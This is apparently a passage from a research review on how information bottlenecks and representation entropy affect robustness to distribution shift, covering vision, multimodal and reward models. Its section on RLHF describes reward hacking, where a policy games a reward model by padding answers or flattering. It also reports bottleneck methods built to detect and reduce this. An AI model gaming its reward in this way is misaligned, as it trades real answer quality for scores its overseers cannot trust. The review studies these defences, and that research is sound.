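*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on broader shifts. A vision transformer normally divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each directly from its pixels. Mao and colleagues first trained a separate encoder, without labels, to reconstruct images through a codebook of 1,024 entries. They then gave the transformer the codebook entry for each patch. One version received only these discrete tokens, and another also received 32 continuous numbers per patch, computed from the pixels. In both versions, the discretisation applies to the transformer's input, and its layers remain continuous.

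The table gives accuracy in per cent for the larger of their main models, trained on ImageNet. The last row is an error index, where lower is better.

| Test images | Pixels only | Discrete tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Artistic renditions | 38.2 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| Stylised images | 10.4 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| Sketches | 28.6 | 39.1 | 34.6 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds and viewpoints) | 28.7 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
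| ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected test set) | 67.3 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | 16.9 | 14.8 | 17.2 |
| Corrupted images (error index) | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |

The model using only discrete tokens matched the pixel model's accuracy on ImageNet and scored 10 to 12 points higher on renditions, stylised images and sketches, so its effective robustness to those three shifts also improved. But it did worse than the pixel model on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and corrupted images. The model combining tokens and pixels beat the pixel model on all seven shifted datasets, although it gained less on renditions, stylised images and sketches than the token-only model did.

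The cap on entropy can't explain the combined model's gains, because the continuous numbers remove the cap. Even for the model with only discrete tokens, the cap is very loose. An image has 196 patches and each token carries at most 10 bits, so the cap is 1,960 bits per image. That is far less than the roughly 1.2 million bits in the raw pixels, but far more than 20.3 bits, the highest entropy that can be measured on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The measured entropy is close to 20.3 bits for all three models if almost every image has its own combination of tokens.

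Changing the cap also had little effect. With a smaller encoder, Mao and colleagues increased the codebook from 1,024 to 8,192 entries, which raised the cap to 2,548 bits. Accuracy on stylised images fell from 22.0% to 20.9%, while accuracy on renditions rose from 45.9% to 46.6%. Both changes are small compared with the gains over the pixel model. Mao and colleagues do not report how many of its codebook entries each model used, so the entropy per token may have changed less than the cap.

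The tokens' loss of texture detail seems to matter more. When Mao and colleagues reconstructed images from the tokens, the shapes of objects mostly survived, but textures often changed. Renditions, stylised images and sketches also keep shapes and change textures, so a model that relies less on texture should do better on them. In a test with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, adding discrete tokens raised the share of decisions based on shape from 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.96 for humans.

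Discrete tokens also made the arrangement of the patches more important. When Mao and colleagues removed information about the patches' positions, the pixel model's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 78.7% to 76.5%, but the accuracy of the model that used only discrete tokens fell to 16.3%. A single token apparently contains too little information for the transformer to recognise an object without the positions of the patches.

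The losses fit this explanation too. The encoder often fails to preserve small objects, and objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. Adding eight continuous numbers per patch reduced the error index on corrupted images from 55.2 to 48.4 but lowered accuracy on renditions from 48.8% to 46.1%.

### Pretraining the codebook

Mao and colleagues also trained transformers on ImageNet-21K, which is about 11 times as large as ImageNet, and then adapted them to ImageNet. They compared a codebook learned from ImageNet with one learned from ImageNet-21K.

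| Transformer's input | Renditions | Stylised images | Sketches | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 51.2 | 13.6 | 37.8 | 49.6 |
| Discrete tokens, codebook from ImageNet | 51.6 | 14.8 | 41.1 | 55.3 |
| Discrete tokens, codebook from ImageNet-21K | 55.3 | 19.7 | 44.7 | 45.9 |

All three transformers were trained on the larger dataset, but using the ImageNet codebook removed most of the advantage on renditions and stylised images. On corrupted images, discrete tokens helped or hurt depending on the codebook. Models whose codebooks have the same cap can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

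In the first experiment, the codebook and the transformer learned from the same dataset, so extra images can't explain the gains, but the additional training to reconstruct the images might. Training the encoder and transformer together worked much less well than training the encoder first, although this could be because gradients passed through the quantiser are unreliable.

To test whether discreteness was necessary, Mao and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous features from a network with the same architecture as the discrete encoder. None of the six feature sizes they tried improved robustness, so the encoder's architecture alone probably did not produce the gains. But they do not say whether this network had the same pretraining, and they give no results for the pretrained encoder's output before rounding. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from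 rounding and how much from pretraining.

### Discrete messages between modules

Some networks consist of modules that exchange information, such as one module for each object in a scene. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, quantised these messages by dividing each one into G segments and replacing each segment with the nearest of L entries in a codebook that all the modules share. Each message can therefore carry at most G log₂ L bits, or about 74 bits for 15 segments and 30 entries.

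Their theory links this cap to generalisation. Consider the part of a model's average loss that comes from any one message. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between its value on n training examples and its true value is at most

α √[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

where α is the largest possible loss. G ln L is the cap on entropy, measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits. For 15 segments, 30 entries, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.05α. The corresponding bound for continuous messages grows with the number of dimensions and has an extra term for sensitivity to noise.

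This argument favours a low cap regardless of the actual entropy, because the bound depends on the number of possible messages, not on how often the modules use each one. But it assumes that new examples come from the training distribution. For distribution shift, Liu and colleagues argue instead that modules can reuse familiar symbols in new combinations. They report better results on out-of-distribution tests with three kinds of network. However, they discretised only part of what the networks passed on. In the transformers, they quantised the output of the attention step in the last two layers and added it to a continuous vector, so the whole representation had no cap.

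In *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) let the network choose among several quantisers for each input and penalised it in proportion to G ln L. They wanted it to send short messages unless an input needed longer ones. The networks had to predict how objects would move in seven Atari games and a simple grid world. They report that the adaptive channel beat a fixed one on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, Ms. Pac-Man, the adaptive channel scored about 0.06, compared with 0.15 for continuous messages.

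Liu and colleagues also tested the adaptive channel on teams of agents that send one another messages. The fixed channel sent one symbol from a list of 16, or at most 4 bits. The adaptive channel could send up to four symbols from a list of 256, or 32 bits, and even its smallest option had as much capacity as the fixed channel. Any advantage may therefore have come from sending more information. They do not describe a shift between training and test data in either set of experiments.

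### Discrete key-value bottlenecks

The discrete key-value bottleneck separates the rounding from what the model learns about a task. In *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), a pretrained encoder produces a vector, and fixed random projections turn it into several shorter ones, called heads. Each head selects the nearest key from its own codebook. Every key has a value attached, and the model predicts the label from the selected values. Träuble and colleagues set the keys before training on the task and then freeze them, so new examples change only the values they select.

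They prove that a shift adds nothing to their bound on the model's error if every shifted input is mapped to the same keys as the original. In that case, the model makes the same prediction for both. This condition can be hard to meet when there are many heads. If each of 64 heads independently has a 1% chance of switching keys, all of them keep their keys only 53% of the time.

Low entropy makes the condition easier to meet but doesn't make the model useful. A bottleneck with a single key would meet it under any shift, but would give every input the same answer. For the model to be useful, the keys have to group inputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the label.

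In their main experiments, Träuble and colleagues trained models on one group of classes after another and found that the bottleneck reduced forgetting of the earlier classes. This is a different problem from robustness to distribution shift, because the training data change over time and the model gets labelled examples of each new class. The benefit comes largely from leaving the values for old inputs unchanged, so it isn't evidence that low entropy protects a trained model from unfamiliar data.

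*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Diera, Galke and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text. When sorting newsgroup posts into 20 categories, a classifier on top of a frozen BERT model was 72.1% accurate without the bottleneck. Adding the bottleneck reduced accuracy to 53.6% when the word representations were averaged before quantising, but raised it to 77.8% when they were averaged afterwards. Both versions had 4,096 keys per codebook, but the second passed many more symbols through the bottleneck. The looser cap therefore did better, though the test data were of the same kind as the training data.

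### Controlling the entropy of the code

In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) kept the codebook the same size and used a penalty to make the model use fewer entries. They trained it to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes and saved encoders at different strengths of the penalty. For each encoder, they then trained a new classifier on one labelled example per group to sort the pictures into tops, shoes and everything else.

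Accuracy peaked at about 70% with a moderate number of codes. When an encoder used many codes, three labelled examples covered only a few of them. When it used too few, pictures from different groups shared a code. One heavily compressed encoder, for instance, gave T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses the same code, although dresses were not in the group of tops. With plenty of labelled examples, all encoders with enough codes performed about equally well.

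This comes closer to varying entropy than changing codebook size does. But Peng and colleagues changed the labels and kept the image distribution the same, so the peak shows how much detail helps in learning a new task from few examples. They also plotted accuracy against reconstruction error, not measured entropy. The penalty, as they write it, applies to H(Z|X), the randomness in the choice of code for each image, and reduces total entropy only indirectly.

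Work on emergent languages, the codes that networks develop when they have to communicate, links entropy to robustness more directly. Kharitonov and colleagues found that trained networks tend to send little more information than the task requires, and that this tendency grows stronger as the channel becomes more discrete. Models with more discrete channels were also more resistant to overfitting and adversarial attacks. But they lowered the entropy by making the channel more discrete during training, so the discreteness could have improved robustness even if the entropy had stayed the same.

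## Bottleneck training in recent systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and small communicating networks. Since 2024, several groups have added bottlenecks to language models and to models that combine language with images, and some of them tested the resulting models under distribution shift. The gains are mostly small, and few of the studies measured how much information passed through the bottleneck. The models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are far behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those systems.

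### A bottleneck inside a multimodal model

A multimodal language model can answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the words of the question. Fog in the picture or a typo in the question can make the answer worse, even if a person would hardly notice the change. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh et al., 2025) tries to prevent this with a bottleneck inside the language model.

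Their main model, LLaVA-1.5, has a language model with 32 layers, and the bottleneck comes after the 24th. Two small networks, one for image vectors and one for text vectors, turn each vector z into a mean μ and a variance σ² for every dimension. The model draws a noisy copy z̃ from this distribution and passes on the average of the original and the copy:

ẑ = ½(z + z̃), with z̃ = μ + σε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Training minimises

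L = L_answer + β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

L_answer is the ordinary error in predicting the answer. The sum measures how far the distribution of z̃ is from a standard Gaussian, which is the same for every input. Averaged over inputs, it is an upper bound on the information z̃ carries about the input, and it is zero when z̃ is pure noise. In a second version, the model learns the reference Gaussian during training.

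The bound doesn't apply to ẑ, the mixture that the remaining layers receive. Even if z̃ were pure noise, ẑ would still contain half of z, so the method combines compression with plain noise injection. The model needs this direct path for z, because training failed to converge when the noisy copy made up 75% or more of the mixture. Training also failed when the bottleneck was in an early layer.

Oh and colleagues tested it by changing 90 image–question pairs in 27 ways. Nine changes affected the image (such as blur, frost and noise), nine affected the question (such as typos, deleted words and translation into Hindi), and nine affected both. A stronger model, GPT-4o, scored each answer against a reference answer. The table gives average scores for the version with a fixed Gaussian.

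| Model | Training | Unchanged | Image changed | Question changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Ordinary | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Bottleneck | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Ordinary | 76.9 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Bottleneck | 76.8 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| Prism 7B | Ordinary | 79.4 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Prism 7B | Bottleneck | 79.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 63.2 |

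The bottleneck raised the average score for every kind of change in all three models, while scores on unchanged questions fell slightly. This suggests that effective robustness improved, since a model that was simply better overall would also have scored higher on unchanged questions. The comparison is also fairly well controlled, because both versions of each model learned from the same data and the researchers chose the bottleneck's settings without looking at the changed questions. But most of the gains are below 2.5 points, measured on only 90 questions. The one large gain, 9.4 points, came from Prism, whose score had dropped the most on changed questions.

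On POPE, a test with 9,000 questions about whether an object is in a picture, the bottleneck raised the smaller LLaVA model's accuracy by 0.9 points on altered images and 0.8 points on the originals, so effective robustness hardly changed. On three sets of unusual questions from real users, the version with a learned Gaussian gained 3.0, 11.9 and 0.4 points, with the smallest gain on the largest set.

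Oh and colleagues also compared their method with two that push a model to keep more information about the image. ROSS trains the model to reconstruct the image, and LIT trains it to predict the question from the image. Both helped somewhat on POPE. With both image and question changed, however, ROSS scored 60.0 and LIT 58.9, below ordinary training (62.3) and the bottleneck (64.4). Few studies compare compression with keeping more information on the same model. In this one, compression performed better under changes that leave the meaning intact.

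It is less clear that compression produced the gains. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty but did not test the same extra layer and noise without any penalty. In the version with a learned Gaussian, they also varied the share of the noisy copy. The score on changed questions was 73.1 with a 10% share and 73.0 with a 50% share, so letting more of the original representation bypass the bottleneck made almost no difference in that version.

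Their measurements also do not give the entropy of the representation. They estimated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions, for the model's representations of original and changed inputs. It fell from 0.068 to 0.047 with the fixed Gaussian. The representations of the changed inputs had therefore moved closer to those of the originals, but two distributions can move closer together without either losing entropy. They also estimated how much the relevance of the answers dropped under shift. It dropped less with the learned Gaussian (0.021) than with the fixed one (0.025), although the fixed one had the higher average scores on all three kinds of change.

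### Reward models and the drifting policy

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model in training, or policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this creates a distribution shift, because the policy moves towards answers that were rare in the set the reward model learned from. If longer answers usually won the comparisons, for example, the policy may raise its score by padding. Researchers call this reward hacking. The policy's training favours whatever the reward model overrates, so this shift leads directly to the reward model's errors, unlike a shift caused by fog or typos.

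*InfoRM* (2024) proposed a bottleneck for reward models, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the work. The bottleneck sits between the language model that reads an answer and the small network that computes the score. It again turns each answer into a Gaussian and draws a sample s from it, but nothing bypasses it. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

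L = −ln sigmoid(r(s_w) − r(s_l)) + β(K_w + K_l),

where r is the score and K is the same distance from a standard Gaussian as before.

Miao and colleagues trained reward models with and without the bottleneck on comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They measured how often each model picked the better of two answers, on two test sets from the same source as the training data and four from other sources. The table gives the average change in accuracy from adding the bottleneck, in percentage points.

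| Language model | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.2 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.4 | +1.3 |

The bottleneck improved accuracy in all 16 out-of-distribution comparisons. In-distribution accuracy barely changed in three of the four models, so these results are some of the most consistent evidence that a general bottleneck can improve effective robustness. However, the test sets contain fixed answers, and a policy in training can drift much further from the original data.

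For the drifting policy, the fair baseline is an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, which most developers already use to keep the policy's word probabilities close to those of the model it started from. GPT-4 compared answers from policies trained this way with answers from policies trained with the bottleneck and no KL penalty. On requests for help, the bottleneck policies won clearly for all four language models. On harmful requests from the same source as the training data, they won 35% to 28% with Llama 2 and 38% to 33% with Mistral, but lost 25% to 27% with Llama 3 and 30% to 38% with Qwen2.5. The remaining comparisons were ties.

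The bottleneck was also useful for detecting reward hacking. Miao and colleagues took the answers of the starting model, computed the mean m and covariance Σ of their representations, and measured how far each new answer lay from them:

D(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)].

Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal answers. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. Policies trained with a penalty on this distance beat the baseline with the KL penalty on all four test sets for all four language models. This result is stronger than the bottleneck's alone, but it comes from keeping the policy near familiar answers, and the distance doesn't measure how many bits the bottleneck carries.

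### Penalising a named bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that general compression can't guarantee the removal of a bias, because nothing in the loss refers to it. Their method instead names an attribute b, such as which of two answers is longer, and maximises

I(preference; answers) − λ I(preference; b),

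where "preference" is the reward model's prediction. During training, a small classifier tries to predict b from the difference between the two answers' representations, and the reward model learns to make that difficult.

Li and colleagues trained two policies with several reward models and averaged their accuracy over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. Compared with the policies before this training, the bottleneck from *InfoRM* lowered accuracy by 0.03 and 0.34 points, while the penalty on length information raised it by 3.37 and 3.57. About three-quarters of the first policy's gain came from a single trivia test. The penalty reduced the correlation between an answer's length and its score only from 0.53 to 0.47, so it weakened the length bias without removing it.

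In another experiment, general compression did better. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some of the training answers, in nine different mixes, so that flattery was an unreliable clue to quality. They tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer began with the phrase. Averaged over the nine mixes, an ordinary reward model chose the better answer 85.7% of the time, one with the general bottleneck 88.3%, and one with the targeted penalty 90.0%. The general bottleneck achieved more than half of the targeted penalty's gain without any information about which phrase to ignore.

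Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to reduce bias without having to name it. They split the representation into a part that determines the score and a part for everything else. A bottleneck penalty compresses the scoring part, and a second term removes from the other part anything that predicts the preference. They report better reward models and policies on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. The loss does not obviously reduce this sensitivity, though. If length predicts preference in the training data, the second term pushes length out of the non-scoring part. Another term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, which encourages the model to keep length in the scoring part. Only the compression penalty counteracts this, and it also applies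 to useful information.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the class from those features alone. The predicted values can still carry extra information about the image. For instance, wing-colour scores of 0.81 and 0.84 might stand for different backgrounds. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty at the concept layer C:

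L = L_class + L_concepts + β I(X;C).

Another version uses the entropy of the concepts instead of an estimate of I(X;C). On a dataset of bird species, both versions raised class accuracy in all seven types of concept model, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +0.3 points.

This study tracked estimates of the mutual information during training, which most of the others did not. But it used the standard test images, so the gains show better accuracy on familiar data and don't establish whether robustness to distribution shift improved.

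### A bottleneck as wide as the input

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied generalisation to entirely new dynamics. They simulated three-dimensional systems, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, and mapped each into ten dimensions with a random rotation and some noise. They trained a network to predict the next time step. The network consisted of a 500-unit reservoir (a recurrent network with fixed random weights), followed by a trainable linear bottleneck and a linear output layer. The loss was the squared prediction error, with no penalty on information.

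The network fitted the three training systems without the bottleneck, but generalised to new rotations of them and to three unseen systems only with it. Performance improved as the bottleneck widened, peaked at ten, the width of the input, and then declined slightly. The learned representation used only about three dimensions even when more were available.

The extra layer's narrow width is unlikely to explain the improvement. The output has ten dimensions, so a single linear output layer already depends on at most ten linear combinations of the 500 units. If the output layer stays fixed, as Rajpal and Goodman describe, a bottleneck of width ten doesn't rule out any predictor the network could use without it. The improvement probably comes from how the extra layer learns across many rotations.

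Rajpal and Goodman did measure information, computing the bottleneck objective under the assumption that all values are Gaussian. The objective rose early in training and fell later, as generalisation improved. But the representation they measured is an exact linear function of the reservoir's state, so its mutual information with that state is infinite under their formula. Any finite value must depend on rounding or on some adjustment in the calculation.

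### Removing channels during training

Schoots and Cope masked features only after training, whereas *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suppresses them while the classifier is being trained. A small network takes the feature channels of an image and multiplies each by a value between 0 and 1. One term of the loss penalises the average of these values. Other terms penalise information about the domain, reward information about the class, and keep the features stable when the network swaps the visual style of two images.

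The two information terms use a version of matrix-based entropy, S, over the images in a batch. For features z, domain d and class y, they are

I(z;d) − I(z;y) = S(d) − S(y) + S(z,y) − S(z,d)

if both have the same weight. The total entropy S(z) cancels, so the method does not directly favour high or low entropy.

Pei and colleagues tested the method on the Camelyon17 tissue images and on photographs from wildlife cameras at 323 sites, and report that it beat existing methods. The loss has six terms, so we can't tell from that comparison how much removing channels contributed. Shrinking a channel doesn't necessarily remove its information, because later weights can scale it up again unless the multiplier is almost zero.

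### What a builder can take from this

If the task is fixed and the nuisance is known, the best choice is to penalize information about that nuisance. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which tested this directly, the targeted penalty beat the general bottleneck in both policies and on average in the flattery test. This evidence is only moderately strong because it comes from the developers of the targeted method and covers a few small models. The right penalty also depends on how the nuisance relates to the label, as Federici and colleagues showed.

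A general bottleneck is reasonable to try if the task is fixed but the nuisance is unknown. Miao and colleagues' 16 consistent gains on new preference data support this fairly well, and the multimodal results do so more weakly. A builder should expect gains of one to three points and compare the model with one that has the same extra layer and noise but no penalty. In a reward model, the bottleneck should not replace a limit on how far the policy can drift, because it performed worse than the ordinary KL penalty on harmful requests with two of the four language models.

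When later tasks are unknown, it is safer to leave the shared encoder uncompressed and put any bottleneck in a separate part for each task. Ruan and colleagues followed this design when they applied an entropy penalty to a frozen CLIP model, so the original features stayed available. Harun and colleagues found that training to raise entropy made a network trained on only ten classes much more reusable. This is good evidence for protecting narrowly trained encoders, but weak evidence for protecting broadly trained ones, where raising entropy helped much less.

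If features can only be removed after training, the safest rule is to keep those with high entropy. In Schoots and Cope's experiment, masking high-entropy features did the most damage on every dataset, though this is a single study with small models. The evidence for removing low-entropy features is much weaker, because doing so clearly beat random masking on only one dataset. Trying this requires a sample of the shifted data and a random mask of the same size for comparison. Replacement values other than 0.5, such as each feature's average, are also worth testing.

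## Where the views part, and experiments that would decide between them

Advice on building robust representations remains tentative because very few studies have changed a representation's entropy and nothing else. Some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers used the same test and the same definition of entropy. Resolving the rest would require new experiments, most of which would need little compute if run on small models.

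### What each view predicts

Supporters of compression mostly test a model on its original task with changed inputs, while supporters of richer representations mostly freeze the encoder and train a new classifier for a new task. Both sets of results can be correct, because a detail that misleads the original classifier may be useful for a later task. The two views conflict when the task stays the same and a shift hides the features that a compressed encoder relies on.

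Researchers can run both tests on one encoder. Suppose the original classifier scores 60% on foggy images, and a new classifier trained on labelled foggy images scores 85% with the same representation. At least 25 points of the original classifier's error then come from its decision rule, not from missing information. Galstyan and colleagues split error into components for a similar purpose, and found that the largest component changed with the method, the dataset and the length of training.

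The views also concern different quantities, the entropy of each feature and the total entropy of the representation. A code of eight independent bits, each on half of the time, has no low-entropy bits, so it should satisfy those who distrust rare features. Its total entropy is only 8 bits, so it should also satisfy those who want a model to keep less information.

Separating these two views requires holding either total entropy or bit entropy fixed while varying the other. Binary and one-hot codes for the same messages have the same total entropy but different bit entropies, so only someone who blames low bit entropy would expect the one-hot model to do worse under shift. To vary total entropy instead, one can compare independent bits with copies of a few bits, since the two can have equal bit entropies.

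The table gives the predictions of a strict version of each view. Many researchers hold weaker ones.

| Experiment | Rare features are fragile | Keep less | Keep more | Content decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask low-entropy bits, same task | Beats a random mask and no mask | Helps less than a random mask, which removes more information | Beats a random mask but not no mask | Depends on what the bits mean |
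| Lower H(Z), same task | No prediction | More robust | Less robust | Depends on what the model drops |
| Lower H(Z), new task | No prediction | No prediction | Worse | Worse if the new task needs what the model dropped |
| Raise bit entropies, same H(Z) | More robust | No change | No change | No change if the content is the same |
| Swap an invariant feature for a spurious one, same entropies | No change | No change | No change | Less robust |

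### Prediction and cause

Developers already measure in-distribution accuracy, so entropy is a useful predictor only if adding it to accuracy improves predictions of robustness. It could do so without causing robustness, because harder tasks, wider layers and different kinds of normalisation can all change entropy, and each may affect robustness in some other way.

Comparing published models can't settle this. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* covered more than 200 image classifiers and found that all the robust ones shared four properties: training on images paired with text, at least 400 million training examples, a large network and long training. If robust models also turned out to have unusual entropy, any of these properties could explain the link.

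### Choosing the shift

On many benchmarks, models that do better in distribution also consistently do better under shift, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". On such a benchmark, entropy can add little to what in-distribution accuracy already predicts. If in-distribution accuracy explains 95% of the variation between models in accuracy under shift, entropy can explain at most another 5%.

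Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that these benchmarks are also a poor test of whether a model avoids spurious features. Relying on a correlation that the shift breaks raises accuracy in distribution and lowers it under the shift, so the two accuracies should not rise together, but on most of the leading benchmarks they do. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing the model on images of patients awaiting a diagnosis would expose this fault, while testing it on images of treated patients from another hospital might not.

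The pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue images and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This inverse relation was no longer visible in the plot when they pooled the networks and kept only the versions with ten passes. An experiment on entropy should therefore save models at several points in training and compare them within each run.

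Averages over a whole test set can hide such relations too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies subsets of standard test sets, some containing more than half of the images, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. The method searches for such subsets, so researchers using it to study entropy would need to find the subsets with one group of models and test the prediction on another.

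Effective robustness is measured against a fitted baseline that relates in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but this relation is not always a straight, rising line. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), spurious correlations can bend it into a moon shape. A model may then lie above a straight baseline just because the true relation is curved. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two accuracies on coloured digits rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels restored the positive relation. The baseline should therefore come from models with the same training data and procedure as the models under test, and the fit should allow for a curve.

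### Replacement values for masked bits

For single features, a natural first step is to repeat Schoots and Cope's masking experiment with more than one replacement value. If a bit is on for 1% of the training images, 0.5 is far from any value it takes in training. The bit's average, 0.01, is close to its usual value of 0, but using it effectively marks the feature as absent. If the feature is on in half of the shifted images, that will be wrong for those images.

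The choice matters most for the low-entropy bits that the hypothesis is about, because their averages are furthest from 0.5. Language models show a similar pattern. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared setting units to zero with setting them to an average value. In five models whose units average almost exactly zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

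A poor choice of replacement values can change a study's conclusion. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a language model that seemed necessary for a prediction and overwrote everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. According to the paper, most of what the model computes at a given position makes the predicted word less likely, so overwriting it with zeros removes that effect. Masking low-entropy bits could likewise raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to how well the model learned them.

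*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each replacement value as one point on a continuous scale. In four language models, the study gradually shifted important neurons from their values for a true statement to those for a false one. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the size of the shift. For a binary code, one could set the masked bits to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, as well as to each bit's average. If low-entropy bits are harmful because of what they encode, masking them should help whether they are set to 0.5 or to their averages. If masking helps only near 0.5, the replacement value is the more likely reason for the improvement.

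The constant that does the least damage is also worth testing. Li and Janson prove that no value chosen independently of the input, even at random, can do less damage on average. The search for this constant should use only training images, since fitting it to shifted images would adapt the model to the shift.

### Matched controls

A random mask is a fair control only if it disturbs the model as much as the mask under test. If masked bits are replaced with 0.5, this condition is met automatically because every masked bit changes by 0.5. If they are replaced with their averages, masking a nearly constant bit changes it very little, so a random mask of the same number of bits would usually cause a larger disturbance.

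Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, addressed a similar problem in an image classifier. They replaced one block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. They then repeated the test with a disturbance of exactly the same size, but shuffled its channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. The two losses were almost equal, so most of the damage came from the disturbance's size and where it entered the network, not from the loss of the block's information. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real replacement did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one, which shows that the method can detect a difference.

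For binary codes, one can record how far the lowest-entropy mask moves each bit and apply changes of the same sizes to randomly chosen bits, each towards its opposite value. The random masks should also match the lowest-entropy mask in two other respects:

- Redundancy, or how well a small classifier can predict each masked bit from the rest of the code.
- Reliance, or how far the correct candidate's score falls when one flips the bit.

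About 200 such masks per model would show where the lowest-entropy mask falls in the distribution. In some models, every low-entropy bit may have low reliance, so no match exists, and those models can't show whether entropy or reliance is responsible.

Redundancy also means that bits which stand in for one another should be masked together, not one at a time. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from the smallest model at once, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by first removing one component and then measuring how much the others matter. In GPT-2, this identified backups with a score of at least 0.94 for each of four replacement methods, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing components one at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75.

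Finally, researchers should measure each bit's entropy and average on both the training and the shifted images, to see whether the harmful bits are just those that became common. The choice of averages can also change the result. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the test images, they found that real replacements did 0.23 points more damage than shuffled ones, but only when they recalculated the averages on the enlarged images instead of using the old ones.

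### Models that differ only in an entropy penalty

Masking can't show what happens when a model learns to use less or more information. To test that, one could train at least 100 copies of one model with the loss

L = L_task + β Ĥ(Z),

where Ĥ is a trainable estimate of the total entropy. A positive β lowers entropy and a negative β raises it. Each run gets its β at random, while the architecture, width, normalisation, data and training time stay the same. A 12-bit channel would make the result easy to check, because it has only 4,096 possible messages. A set of 50,000 images supplies about 12 per message, enough for a reasonable estimate of H(Z) by counting.

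A separate group of models with β = 0 and different amounts of training data would provide the baseline for effective robustness. For each model i with effective robustness Eᵢ, one then fits

Eᵢ = a + b Hᵢ + errorᵢ.

The slope b is the change in effective robustness, in percentage points, per extra bit of entropy. On that shift, a negative slope favours keeping less information, and a positive slope favours keeping more. The researchers should also report raw OOD accuracy at each β, since random assignment makes that comparison fair without a baseline.

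This still wouldn't prove that entropy is the cause, since the penalty may also change how spread out the representation is or how easily the network trains. Changing entropy in a second way, such as by adding noise to the channel, would help test this. If models trained in the two ways have the same entropy but differ in robustness, something other than entropy must also affect robustness.

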